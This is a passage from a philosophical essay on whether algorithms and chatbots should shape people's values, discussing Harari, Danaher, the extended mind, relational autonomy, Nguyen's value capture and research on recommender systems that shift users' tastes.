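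In another test, closer to Harari's claim, Youyou and colleagues used the computer's personality judgements to predict outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. For some outcomes, these judgements predicted better than people's self-rated personality scores. But asking people about their politics is a better method than inferring them from how agreeable they say they are. The study also did not measure what people valued on reflection, or whether following a computer's advice would have improved their lives. A chatbot company with years of someone's conversations has far richer material than likes and can presumably predict more, but it would still need an argument for why that person should do what it recommends.

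### From prediction to authority

Predicting what someone will choose does not show what is worth choosing. Suppose an algorithm predicts, with near certainty, that a man who has sworn off gambling will place a bet on Saturday. He learns something about himself from the prediction, but he has no more reason to bet than before.

Harari could make a good reply: the algorithm could also predict how the man will feel on Sunday, or in ten years. Harari himself mentions regret when he says that people choose badly. If feelings are the highest authority, then whoever predicts them best is the best judge of what to do. This should trouble anyone who thinks that a good life is simply one that feels good, but Kant or Mill would have no reason to concede anything.

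The reply works less well for large decisions, because they change the people who make them. The daughter with the job offer might be glad in ten years that she went abroad. If she stayed, she might be just as glad that she looked after her father. Even with accurate forecasts of both feelings, she would not know which life to choose. And if the algorithm can shape her feelings as well as forecast them, her later contentment is poor evidence that its advice was good.

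Critics have also attacked Harari's biological claim that "organisms are algorithms." It is the main target of *Are We Algorithms*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that objects to reductive metaphors. A scientist can model digestion with an algorithm without supposing that a stomach runs one. Harari leaves room for doubt, asking at the end of *Homo Deus* whether organisms really are just algorithms. His claim about prediction does not need the premise. Meteorologists forecast storms without believing that storms run algorithms, and the likes study worked without any theory of the brain.

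Harari does use the premise to deny feelings special authority, but this creates a problem for his argument. If feelings deserve no authority because evolution shaped them to spread genes, then an algorithm whose only qualification is reading those feelings accurately deserves none either. He could answer that feelings only had practical authority, as the best available guide to decisions. But a guide can be better or worse only relative to some aim, and neither biology nor data determines which aim a person ought to have.

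Being right is also different from having the right to decide. A surgeon may know much better than her patient which operation would prolong his life, but she still needs his consent. As the philosopher David Estlund put it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Google Maps passes this test on most journeys. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and choosing a spouse is surely one of them.

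Harari expects people to give algorithms their authority voluntarily, which suggests that they consent. Their consent would be a strong answer to concerns about this shift if they knew what they were agreeing to, but in his account they hand over authority gradually as they accept convenient recommendations.

### Danaher on public decisions

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher asked what happens to the legitimacy of coercive public decisions, such as tax audits, when officials rely on algorithms to make them. He used "algocracy" as a neutral term for a system of governance in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and thereby limit what people in it can do. He took the term from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who distinguished algocracies from markets, where prices constrain people, and from bureaucracies, where rules do.

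Danaher argued that a legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms limits both and so threatens legitimacy, even if the decisions improve. He modelled this argument on Estlund's objection to giving power to those who know best. He also separated it from the more familiar complaint about covert data collection, since a government could obtain every record with full consent and still use the records in ways that nobody can follow.

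Danaher illustrated the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher feared that a series of sensible improvements could leave public administration in the same condition. He argued that to treat citizens as equals, a state must let them examine and challenge the factors its programs use. Telling a taxpayer that a program picks out likely evaders is not enough, in his view. Harari gives a private-sector example of the same problem, in which a bank refuses a loan because "the algorithm said 'no'" and cannot explain why.

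Danaher did not want governments to dismantle their algorithms. Software can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation can protect minorities from biased officials. Danaher looked for ways to keep people involved but doubted that any would be enough alone. Human reviewers may be unable to interpret a system, and if they can, ordinary citizens will have to defer to the reviewers. Giving every citizen an AI assistant to explain official algorithms might only lead people to defer to the assistant. He pointed to chess, where teams of humans and computers were then playing the best games, but top-ranked players could be poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too often.

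Danaher's requirement that people understand public decisions is demanding. No citizen understands all the laws that bind her, and many people already need an accountant to explain their taxes. Danaher accepted this, but saw it as a compromise that societies should try to improve on. That is a fair reply, although it implies that algorithms worsened an old defect in government rather than created it. His argument also addresses a different problem from Harari's. A parliament could set every goal itself and still leave citizens unable to follow how officials pursue those goals. Someone who lets a chatbot choose her ambitions is not coercing anybody, so his requirement does not apply to her.

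### *Nexus* and later statements

In *Homo Deus*, Harari argued that algorithms gain authority mainly by reading people's feelings. *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, instead emphasises that AI can make decisions and produce new ideas, which no printing press or radio could do. On Rich Roll's podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post), he said he would call a coffee machine AI if it invented a drink that no human had thought of and made him a cup without being asked. He prefers the phrase "alien intelligence" and stresses that nobody can predict how such a system will develop.

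The later book is also more openly critical of faith in data, and rejects the idea that more information naturally leads to more truth. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari said that the truth is complicated and often painful, whereas fiction can be as simple as its author likes. A system that is good with language might therefore win authority by telling attractive stories, even with little information about its listeners. Harari's main remedy is to protect institutions that can find and correct their own mistakes, such as courts, a free press and scientific journals.

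This version does not depend on the likes study or on the idea that organisms are algorithms, so it avoids some of the objections to *Homo Deus*. But the coffee machine is a weak example of a machine setting values, since it has only found a new way to please a man who already likes coffee. A machine that persuaded him to care about something else would be a better example. Researchers have begun to test how far chatbots can change what people care about.

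In talks in 2025, Harari described a "paradox of trust". AI developers say they must move fast because they cannot trust their human rivals, yet they expect to be able to trust the superintelligent machines they are building. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would take over everything made of words, including law and the religions founded on books. He asked what would happen to Judaism, where people gain authority by learning texts, once an AI could remember every text.

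Judaism's own texts suggest that knowledge might not be enough for authority over religious law. In a story from the Talmud, a voice from heaven sides with Rabbi Eliezer in a legal dispute, but his colleagues overrule him because the law "is not in heaven" and the majority of the rabbis must decide it.

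## The objection that people have always relied on institutions and tools, 1998 to 2026

The rabbis' majority ruling spared each believer from working out the law alone. Most communities have had a similar arrangement, so it is reasonable to ask why taking values from software should be any worse.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have depended on culture since they began to speak, and on institutions that condense what many others know. A buyer who sees a price learns something about costs and shortages without studying the industry. Large AI models condense written culture in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues add that advances in printing helped bring about the Enlightenment. Even Kant's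 reading public, whose members were supposed to think for themselves, therefore relied on a technology to do so.

Farrell and colleagues also deny that large models are intelligent agents, but the objection does not depend on that claim, because people relied on priests, who are intelligent agents, long before they had printed books. Farrell and colleagues consider many of the old worries about print, markets and bureaucracy justified, so the history does not show that new technologies are harmless. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Cosma Shalizi write that such systems regularly look monstrous to people subject to the power they create.

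The objection tends to combine four claims: that outside influence on values is unavoidable, that it is often good for the person influenced, that algorithms may shape people's values if churches and schools may, and that nobody has an untouched inner self to protect. Each claim draws on a different body of philosophy, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

### Tools as parts of the mind

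In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the head takes about 1,000. Players therefore turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) used this finding to argue that thinking need not happen inside the head. They count something in the world as part of a person's thinking if it does a job that everyone would call thinking had it happened in the brain.

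Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook he always carries. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They suggest that desires might extend in the same way, so that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals could hold some of the customer's desires.

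In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Andy Clark turned this into a claim about human nature. He argued that human brains evolved to combine with outside resources, and that a person with a pencil is already a sort of cyborg. He applied the idea to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which describes building "hybrid thinking systems" as basic to what people are. If a chatbot can be part of a user's mind, then perhaps no outsider has decided anything when the chatbot ranks her career above her family.

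Clark and Chalmers consider Otto's notebook a clear case of the extended mind because he rarely acts without consulting it, he can reach the information easily, he automatically accepts what he finds, and each entry is there because he consciously accepted it earlier. A chatbot's new answer about what matters in life lacks the last of these features, because the user has never considered it before. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) places work with generative AI in its own category, between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend the mind outwards.

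Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past acceptance is essential, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. But dropping the requirement would not help the objection much, because a chatbot's answers would then belong most fully to the users who accepted them automatically, which is the behavior the critics fear. Something can also be part of a person's mind without being under her control, as a phobia is.

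Critics of algorithmic systems can also use the theory. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a company that alters a chatbot a user relies on to think is doing something like rewriting Otto's notebook without his knowledge.

The objection can rest on a weaker claim than the extended mind thesis. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* distinguishes that thesis from "embedded" cognition, on which tools support thinking without becoming parts of it. The embedded view is enough to show that people have always depended on tools. Clark, in a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, called the organism the "core and currently the most active element" in human thinking. This is plainly true of Otto and his notebook, but less obviously true of someone who asks a chatbot what to want and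 adopts its answer.

### Relationships that build autonomy and relationships that damage it

Feminist philosophers defended dependence for a different reason, objecting to an ideal of autonomy modelled on the self-made man, who needs nobody and values his independence above his family. Mackenzie and Stoljar (2000), in *Relational autonomy*, collected essays on the alternative, which starts from the conviction that people are "socially embedded" and form their identities within relationships. According to Baumann (2008), philosophers had by then largely moved from debating whether autonomy has social conditions to debating what those conditions are.

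The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* separates two versions of the idea. On causal accounts, parents, teachers and friends help a person develop the skills autonomy requires. On constitutive accounts, social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so a slave lacks it however clearly he thinks. Both versions support the claim that influence is often good. The philosopher Diana Meyers gives the example of education programmes for women in communities that practise genital cutting, one of which invited women to imagine the lives of others who shared their religion but not their culture. Such a programme influences a woman's values from outside, but it may well leave her better able to judge the custom for herself.

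But relational theorists also wanted to explain how relationships can damage autonomy. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, describes their aim as distinguishing the social influences that support a person's agency from those that hinder it. One of their standard examples is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who is content to buy the clothes her husband prefers, move to whatever city suits his career and form hardly any interests of her own. Susan Wolf's JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, grows up to adopt his father's values wholeheartedly. Neither case involves a computer, yet the damage to JoJo's judgement seems at least as bad as any that an algorithmic feed has done.

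John Christman has proposed a test for telling the two kinds of influence apart. A desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. The daughter with the job offer could apply this test to the desires shaped by her feed and to those shaped by her father's teaching.

Paul Benson showed a weakness in Christman's test with the example of a successful student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she might not object even if she saw how she acquired them. The test would therefore detect a moderately effective influence but miss a completely effective one. Uma Narayan's looser standard does no better, because it counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion. By that measure, the Deferential Wife and nearly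 every adult chatbot user are autonomous.

Khader (2020) points out that oppressed people absorb the norms that hold them down but also negotiate with them and resist them, so not everyone under a strong influence is its dupe. Users of feeds, whose situation is usually far milder, presumably do the same.

### Ultrasound and the decisions of parents

Technology can affect people's values without giving advice. Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, shows this with the scans that Dutch clinics then offered to all pregnant women. The scan at 10 to 12 weeks helped estimate the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of the fold at the back of the neck. Clinics used the scan at 20 weeks to check for other defects, and abortion was still legal at that stage of pregnancy under certain conditions.

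Verbeek, a philosopher of technology, argues that the scanner shapes how parents see the fetus and their own role. It makes an 11-week fetus look as large as a newborn and shows it floating free of its mother's body, which encourages parents to see a separate person. It also measures the fetus for signs of disease, which presents it as a patient, and makes the parents responsible for deciding whether the pregnancy should continue. Declining the scan is also a decision, made in a society that expects couples to accept. If the early scan suggested a high risk of Down's syndrome, only a further test could confirm it or rule it out, and about one such test in 250 caused a miscarriage. Verbeek observes that for many parents the risk of miscarriage was higher than the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

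The scanner raises a moral question but doesn't answer it. Its images may discourage abortion by making parents more attached to the fetus, while detecting a defect may encourage it. A chatbot can both raise a question and recommend an answer, so it is closer to Kant's pastor than to a medical instrument.

Since people cannot escape such influences, Verbeek sees freedom as a way of relating to them rather than as their absence. Parents can use the scan only to find out the due date, choose to have every test after thinking it over, or refuse them all. *The technological mediation of morality* (2021), a post on John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, likewise holds that everyone who designs or uses a technology has some say in its moral significance. Some have much more say than others. Verbeek admits that parents who ask only for the due date may still search the practitioner's face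 for bad news. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines laws that require a woman to have a scan and see the images before she can have an abortion. Lawmakers have chosen how the technology will influence her, and she can refuse only by giving up the abortion.

Verbeek also warns against judging new technology by present morals. People once condemned anaesthesia on moral and religious grounds, but today it would be immoral to operate without it. The example is persuasive mainly because patients have always had reason to avoid pain. Later approval proves little on its own, since people whose values have changed tend to approve of the change whether it was good or bad.

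### How technology changes moral beliefs

Ultrasound is one case of a much wider pattern that Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, set out to classify. They describe six ways in which technology alters what people believe to be good or right, and leave open whether what really is good or right ever changes:

- It can add options. Mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep a body going after the brain had failed, which raised the question of whether doctors could do so to preserve organs for donation.
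- It can change the cost of acting on a value. By some estimates, effective contraception cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%, and the taboo on sex outside marriage weakened.
- It can make new relationships possible, with distant people and perhaps with machines.
- It can change what people expect of each other, as email did when employers came to expect a quick reply.
- It can shift power. Car salespeople in the United States became more honest once customers could compare prices online.
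- It can change how people see a situation, as the scan did for Verbeek's parents.

Danaher and Sætra accept that ideologies, institutions and material conditions help settle these matters alongside technology. A reply, *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, adds that new concepts, such as "brain death", play a part. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* examines four historical episodes of radical moral change and also finds several mechanisms at work.

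This history creates a serious difficulty for critics of algorithms. Contraception changed the sexual morality of whole societies without anyone first persuading the public, yet few people now think their views on the subject are any less their own because of it. If it were wrong in itself for a technology to change people's values, the pill would be as suspect as any algorithmic feed. The critics' best answer is that the pill gave people something new to think about and left them able to think about it, and many considered it and kept their old views. That answer succeeds, but it means critics have to show that people have lost the ability to weigh and revise their values, not just that their values have changed.

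### A church, a school, a newspaper, a feed and a chatbot

A more direct reply to the objection is that algorithms differ from the older sources of values. The comparison below covers typical cases, although churches in particular vary widely.

| | Church | School | Newspaper | Ranked feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Clergy, elders or members | Government, a church or private owners | Owner and editors | A company | A company |
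| Are its values stated? | Mostly, in creeds and sermons | Partly, in the curriculum | Partly, in editorials | Seldom | Partly, in published guidelines |
| Can members argue back and change it? | From voting on policy to no say at all | Parents somewhat, pupils little | They can write letters | They can adjust settings or complain | They can argue with it but rarely change it |
| How easily can one leave? | From easily to at the cost of one's family | Hard for children | Easily | Easily, unless friends are there | Easily |
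| How many people does one source reach? | Dozens to over a billion | Hundreds, or millions through a national curriculum | Thousands to millions | Up to billions | Up to about a billion |
| How fast does it change? | Over decades or centuries | Over years | New content daily, outlook over years | Within days | Within months, sometimes overnight |
| Does it adapt to each person? | A priest can | A teacher can, a little | No | Yes | Yes |

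A few companies control the largest feeds and chatbots. Control of the press in a free country is less concentrated, but concentrated control is not new. Many people have lived under a single permitted church or a state that ran every school and broadcaster. Farrell and colleagues note that editors, peer review and libel laws eventually tempered the effects of print, and that these checks appeared only because people worked for them. Concentrated control is a reason to worry about algorithms as long as the equivalent checks on them are weak.

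A churchgoer can read the creed, but people who use a feed can seldom find out exactly what its ranking rewards. Older institutions have hidden values too. Schools teach obedience and competition without listing them in the curriculum, and a newspaper's owner may have interests that the paper never mentions. Chatbots do rather better here, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about the values they want their models to have. But these documents describe only what the companies intend, and Farrell and Shalizi point out that much of what happens inside the models remains obscure. The lack of stated values is therefore a serious charge against most feeds and a lesser one against chatbots.

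Older institutions have often been less tolerant of argument than algorithmic systems are. From the sixteenth century until 1966 the Catholic Church kept an index of forbidden books, which came to include Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* and everything Sartre wrote. People can contradict a chatbot without fear that it will punish them. But winning the argument usually changes only that conversation, while believers have sometimes reformed their churches and parents can vote out a school board. Newspaper readers never had much of this power either, but the lack of it is still a reason to object to algorithms, because people who each talk to a machine alone have no meeting where they can discover that they share a complaint.

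Algorithmic systems are usually easier to leave than institutions. Jehovah's Witnesses and the Old Order Amish shun some former members, so a person who leaves may lose her parents and most of her friends. Deleting an app rarely has such serious consequences. Technology also affects how easily people can leave older communities. Danaher and Sætra mention that a gay teenager from a conservative village can now more easily find a welcoming community elsewhere, but that phone cameras make it riskier for a girl in a strict religious community to break its rules among friends. However, being able to leave a church or a feed easily protects only people who still want to leave.

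Algorithmic systems and older institutions differ less in the number of people they reach than it seems. The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members, more than most algorithmic systems have users, but it reaches them through some 400,000 priests, who do not all give the same advice. A chatbot company can change the advice all its users get by changing one model. That is a reason not to rely on any single system, but whether it also makes a whole culture more uniform is an empirical question. Feeds also take up far more of people's time than most churches do. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* estimates that recommender systems steer about a fifth of waking life. This is a rough figure, since it assumes that people spend five hours a day on social media, video and music, and that recommendations influence two-thirds of that time.

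Algorithms also change faster than creeds. Farrell and Shalizi explain that the models behind feeds can change quickly because they are cheap to re-estimate, while the largest language models are expensive to train and change less often. Such speed leaves no time for the long testing on which Burke's trust in custom rested, so someone who found last year's chatbot wise has less reason to trust this year's. Speed can also be a merit, since a slow institution may keep a cruel rule for centuries.

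Adaptation to the individual seems to merit the most concern. Confessors and private tutors have always adapted what they say, but each could know only a limited number of people, and no earlier institution could adapt to a billion at once. A system adapted to one person could avoid the problem Mill raised, that a sound custom may not suit her, but outsiders cannot easily check what it does. A congregation hears one sermon and can argue about it, and a newspaper's critics can quote what it printed. If a feed shows each person something different, neither she nor anyone else can easily see which way it has been pushing her. A chatbot user is a little better off because she can show the conversation to a friend.

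The Cosmos Institute argues that the new danger is to deliberation itself. Its essay describes a spectrum of technologies, from those that extend a person's judgement, through those that arrange her choices or imitate her judgement, to those that replace it. The worry is that people who only select from finished answers will get out of practice at forming their own. Mill had the same worry about custom, but a chatbot can now supply finished answers on nearly any subject and defend them when the reader objects. The essay notes in chatbots' favour that people usually ask them for recommendations, whereas feeds make recommendations unasked. C. Thi Nguyen answers the objection more narrowly, by looking at what happens to a value when an institution turns it into a metric.

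### Which of the four claims survive

Outside influence is unavoidable because, as Shalizi (2025) observes, culture can pass from one mind to another only through something external, such as speech, writing or example. This defeats any version of the argument that requires people to invent their values alone. But it does not follow that any particular influence is unavoidable. Children have to learn a language from somebody, but they don't have to learn what to admire from a feed designed to increase viewing time. Similarly, medical images may inevitably have some influence once scanners exist, but legislators can still choose whether to make women look at them.

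Influence is often good, and critics who treat every change a machine makes in someone's values as an injury are mistaken. But to show that a particular chatbot is a good influence, its defenders need evidence of how it affects its users, just as Meyers's educators would need evidence about their programmes.

The claim that algorithms may do whatever churches and schools may do is defensible only as a demand for consistency. A critic who objects when a chatbot's users cannot weigh its answers should object at least as strongly to a sect that punishes members for weighing its teachings. But societies limit how churches and schools may shape values. Most people would accept a sermon but not hypnosis, and many governments inspect schools. Treating algorithms the same way would therefore mean limiting them too, and those limits may need to differ where a system adapts privately to each user.

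The remaining claim is that there is no untouched inner self to protect. Philosophers still disagree about whether autonomy requires a "true" self, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Future Vibes' *What Algorithms Reveal About Human Freedom*, which draws on the essayist Daniele Cavalli and the sociologist Andreas Reckwitz, accepts that autonomy doesn't require such a self and that none exists. It still argues for protecting autonomy by improving the conditions in which people develop it. This is consistent, because critics of algorithms need to protect an ability to weigh and revise values, and people can lose an ability even if they got it entirely from others. Children learn to speak only from other people, for example, but a stroke can still take speech away. The claim would also excuse too much. If there were nothing to protect, a hypnotist who planted new desires in someone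 would not wrong her, and JoJo's father would not have wronged his son by raising him to enjoy cruelty.

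## Metrics and ranked feeds: a narrower argument, 2018 to 2026

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) accepts most of the objection that people have always relied on outside sources for their values. He calls it naive to think that values spring from "some magical inner place", and he agrees that people usually get them from parents, friends and cultures. But he argues that people lose something when they adopt a ready-made value without changing it.

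### What counts as value capture

Nguyen's definition has three parts. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of some value, typically simplified, standardised or expressed as a number. Third, this version comes to dominate their practical reasoning in that area of life, and they do not modify it.

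Nguyen gives the example of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, devices that count steps. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. Her friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but put steps first because steps, unlike friendship, came with a number.

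The case of American law schools rests on more evidence. Nguyen takes it from *Engines of Anxiety*, in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder study the US News & World Report rankings. Before the rankings appeared, applicants visited schools, talked to people and read about each school's mission, which might be legal scholarship, corporate practice or service to a poor community. Choosing often made them ask what they wanted from a legal career. Espeland and Sauder studied applicants' online discussions and found that most came to want the "best" school, as the rankings defined it. Schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most eventually gave the mission up.

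Nguyen does not count the schools as a clear case, because administrators could chase a ranking without caring about it. Some applicants were also being practical, since employers look at rankings too. Espeland and Sauder judged that most cared about rank for its own sake, although forum posts don't always reveal people's motives.

Value capture requires more than using a metric. A woman who wants to feel better in her body may aim for a daily number of steps because "feel better" is hard to act on. The number is only a proxy as long as she checks every few months whether the walking helps, and changes the target if it doesn't. Value capture has occurred when she no longer checks and keeps walking even though her knees hurt. Nguyen has heard many people describe this shift happening to them over several years.

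People may not notice when a metric starts to guide their judgments, because they can still describe their values in the same way. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by its citation count. Nguyen calls this "application capture", and a survey of her stated values would not detect it.

### The argument from fit

People often buy a Fitbit hoping the number will motivate them, so Nguyen needs to identify a harm that remains even when they consent. He builds on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people learn what to care about. They try out a goal for a while and adjust it according to how they feel. Interest and enjoyment are signs that the goal suits them, while boredom and dread are signs that it does not.

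Nguyen adjusted his own values in rock climbing. Climbers grade routes by difficulty, and most beginners try to move up the scale. Some thrive on that, but he was miserable. He decided instead to look for elegant routes and climb them as delicately as he could, and then his trips left him rested and happy. Value capture prevents this kind of adjustment, so people tend to end up with values that suit them less well, and their lives go worse as a result.

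Nguyen doubts that better metrics are the answer, because large institutions probably can't provide ones that fit individuals. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. It was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, so only people who knew the area could apply the measure. A distant official can count acres much more easily, but ten acres may feed a family in one place and not in another. Large institutions need measures that strangers can apply and compare, so they leave out the local detail that would make the measures fit individuals.

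The argument resembles Mill's point that a sound custom may not suit a particular person. One weakness is that a person's values can suit circumstances that are themselves the problem. The Deferential Wife, for example, may have spent years adjusting her wishes to her marriage, and she may be neither bored nor unhappy.

The argument also assumes that a person knows more about her own case than the source of the value does. That is plainly true when the source is a step counter, but it would be less clear with a system that had read years of her messages. If Harari is right that algorithms will come to understand people's feelings better than they do themselves, the argument from fit could even support letting the algorithm tailor her values. Nguyen could reply that the relevant feelings often do not exist yet. He avoided most exercise for the first two decades of his life, and he came to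 love climbing by doing it.

### Inherited values and the footnote on autonomy

The reply to the reliance objection depends on the third part of the definition. A friend taught Nguyen to hear what was good in jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if he still valued exactly the same things in it ten years later. Families, religions and cultures can likewise provide a "starting seed". Someone who grows up in a religion and comes to care more about its charity than its ceremonies has adapted what she inherited, so this is not value capture.

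This test applies equally to old and new sources, so a chatbot whose suggestions people argued with and reworked would pass. Metrics do badly because users cannot change, for example, how a Fitbit counts steps or how a magazine weighs test scores. Nguyen compares adopting such a value to clicking "accept" on a software licence, where the only choice is to accept all the terms or none.

In an earlier version of *Value Capture*, Nguyen argued that value capture violates autonomy. He reports in footnote 10 of the published version that this argument "could not survive contact" with the literature on relational autonomy. He would have needed a condition that captured people fail but that autonomous people with socially acquired values meet. He is undecided whether a more refined version could work. The preprint's abstract still includes the claim that captured people outsource "a central component"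 of their autonomy.

Giving up that claim makes the case easier to defend, because critics of algorithms can then argue that outsourced values are bad for people without first settling what autonomy is. But they can no longer say that everyone who adopts a ready-made value has lost something. If the standard goal suits a climber perfectly, the argument from fit gives her no reason to change it.

### When shared standards are worth the cost

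Nguyen accepts that some goals, such as cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, work only if many people hold them in the same form, and that a precise common target may then be worth the loss of fit. He thinks this loss occurs even when nobody imposes the target. In a slightly fictionalised example, humanities staff at his university agreed to campaign for 5% more posts and for more people of colour on the faculty. He would also have liked to campaign for creative work, but nobody could track creativity from year to year. He calls it "value swamping" when a target that people set together comes to dominate the rest of a person's values.

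Nguyen's solution is "value federalism", modeled on the way nations, states and cities each make their own laws. People would pursue some values on the largest scale, some in small communities and some alone. He sees little benefit in everyone sharing one specification of fitness, musical taste or family life.

Defenders of metrics can add that a common standard can help people who lack informal knowledge. An applicant with no lawyers in her family may learn from a public ranking what a better-connected applicant learns from relatives. Somebody also has to decide which values belong at which level, and a health minister might well think that fitness is a national matter.

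In *The Score*, published in January 2026, Nguyen asks who controls the metric. According to *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about the book, he loves scoring systems in games, where players take up an artificial goal for the sake of the struggle and can drop it whenever they like. Employees, however, may lose their jobs if they ignore their targets. Where people cannot quit, he recommends some ironic distance, such as wanting subscribers only as a means of communicating and being willing to give some up. He has also let students in one of his classes design their own grading system.

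In the book, Nguyen also gives metrics some credit. In his account of policing in New York, clear figures on arrests and closed cases at first exposed corruption and bias, but officers then learned to improve their figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes. He admits he learned the story from the television drama *The Wire*, so it is more an illustration than evidence.

Another new theme is that metrics conceal choices. Nguyen argues in *Objectivity Laundering* that a number can look so scientific that people do not realise there was anything to decide. The daughter with the job offer was in this position when she saw a ranked list without its weights. His counterexample, as described in the study guide SuperSummary, is the website BoardGameGeek, which gives each game an average rating but also makes it easy to find thousands of individual reviews and personal rankings.

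In interviews about the book, Nguyen defines value capture more loosely. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* quotes him as saying that a simplified version of a person's values "takes over". That wording omits the condition that the person does not modify the value. Nguyen used that condition to answer the reliance objection, so the 2024 definition is safer.

### How a feed can shift tastes

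A ranked feed can affect people's values without showing them a score. The company measures clicks or viewing time, and its software selects posts to increase that number. Nguyen's examples of value capture include newspapers that pursue page views over their own judgment of what is newsworthy. A platform that set out to connect friends could similarly come to pursue viewing time over that aim, which would affect users who never see the metric.

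*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why such software might change people's tastes even though nobody designed it to. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content is available for them or because people who have them watch more. A system that maximises engagement over a long period therefore achieves higher engagement if its users acquire those tastes. During training, the system repeats whatever has raised engagement, including any sequence of videos that happens to change what people like.

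Suppose a woman likes gardening videos. If the system shows her those, she watches for 20 minutes a day, or 600 minutes over 30 days. If it shows her videos of celebrity quarrels instead, she watches for only 10 minutes a day for the first five days, but by then she has acquired the taste, and she watches for 30 minutes on each of the remaining 25 days, for a total of 5 × 10 + 25 × 30 = 800 minutes. A system rewarded on the monthly total therefore earns more reward by changing her taste than by serving the one she has.

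A system rewarded only on today's minutes would stay with gardening, because it yields 20 minutes rather than 10. Over *T* days, where *T* is at least five, the first plan yields 20*T* minutes and the second yields 50 + 30(*T* − 5), or 30*T* − 100. The second yields more whenever *T* is more than 10. Neither total reflects that the woman's tastes have changed, or whether she is glad of it.

Short-sighted systems can shift tastes as well. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a system trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers compared these changes with how preferences would develop if the feed picked items at random. On their measure of unwanted change, the long-term system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which in turn did 40% worse than a system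 with a penalty for shifting preferences. But the researchers noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much this happens with real users. Their measure can also penalise good changes, so it might count against a feed that taught someone to love opera.

Real viewing figures are hard to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large short-video platform's attempt to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a randomly chosen group of users a feed that boosted videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to rest. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

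Luo and colleagues think the system had previously shown some users too few celebrity videos for them to find out that they liked them. On this explanation, the reminders revealed a taste that the platform had not created, and the system then recommended more of the same. Viewing time could rise whether a platform reveals a taste or creates one, and the woman with the gardening videos might have had a weakness for celebrity quarrels all along. Even then, her viewing time would measure only what she will watch at 3 a.m., which may differ from what she thinks is worth her time.

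Feeds also raise a problem for the argument from fit, because they adapt to each person, whereas a step counter imposes one standard on everybody. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) suggests an answer. It models a consumer who learns from experience what she values, while a provider chooses which experiences to offer. She learns her preferences if the experiences vary enough, but may never learn them if they are too similar. A feed could thus match every video to a user's known tastes and still deprive her of the variety she needs to discover what else she might care about.

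### Experiments on feeds and political attitudes

Researchers have tested real feeds mostly for their effects on politics. A 2018 experiment found that people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. It could not show whether the ranking was responsible, since they had given up everything else on Facebook too.

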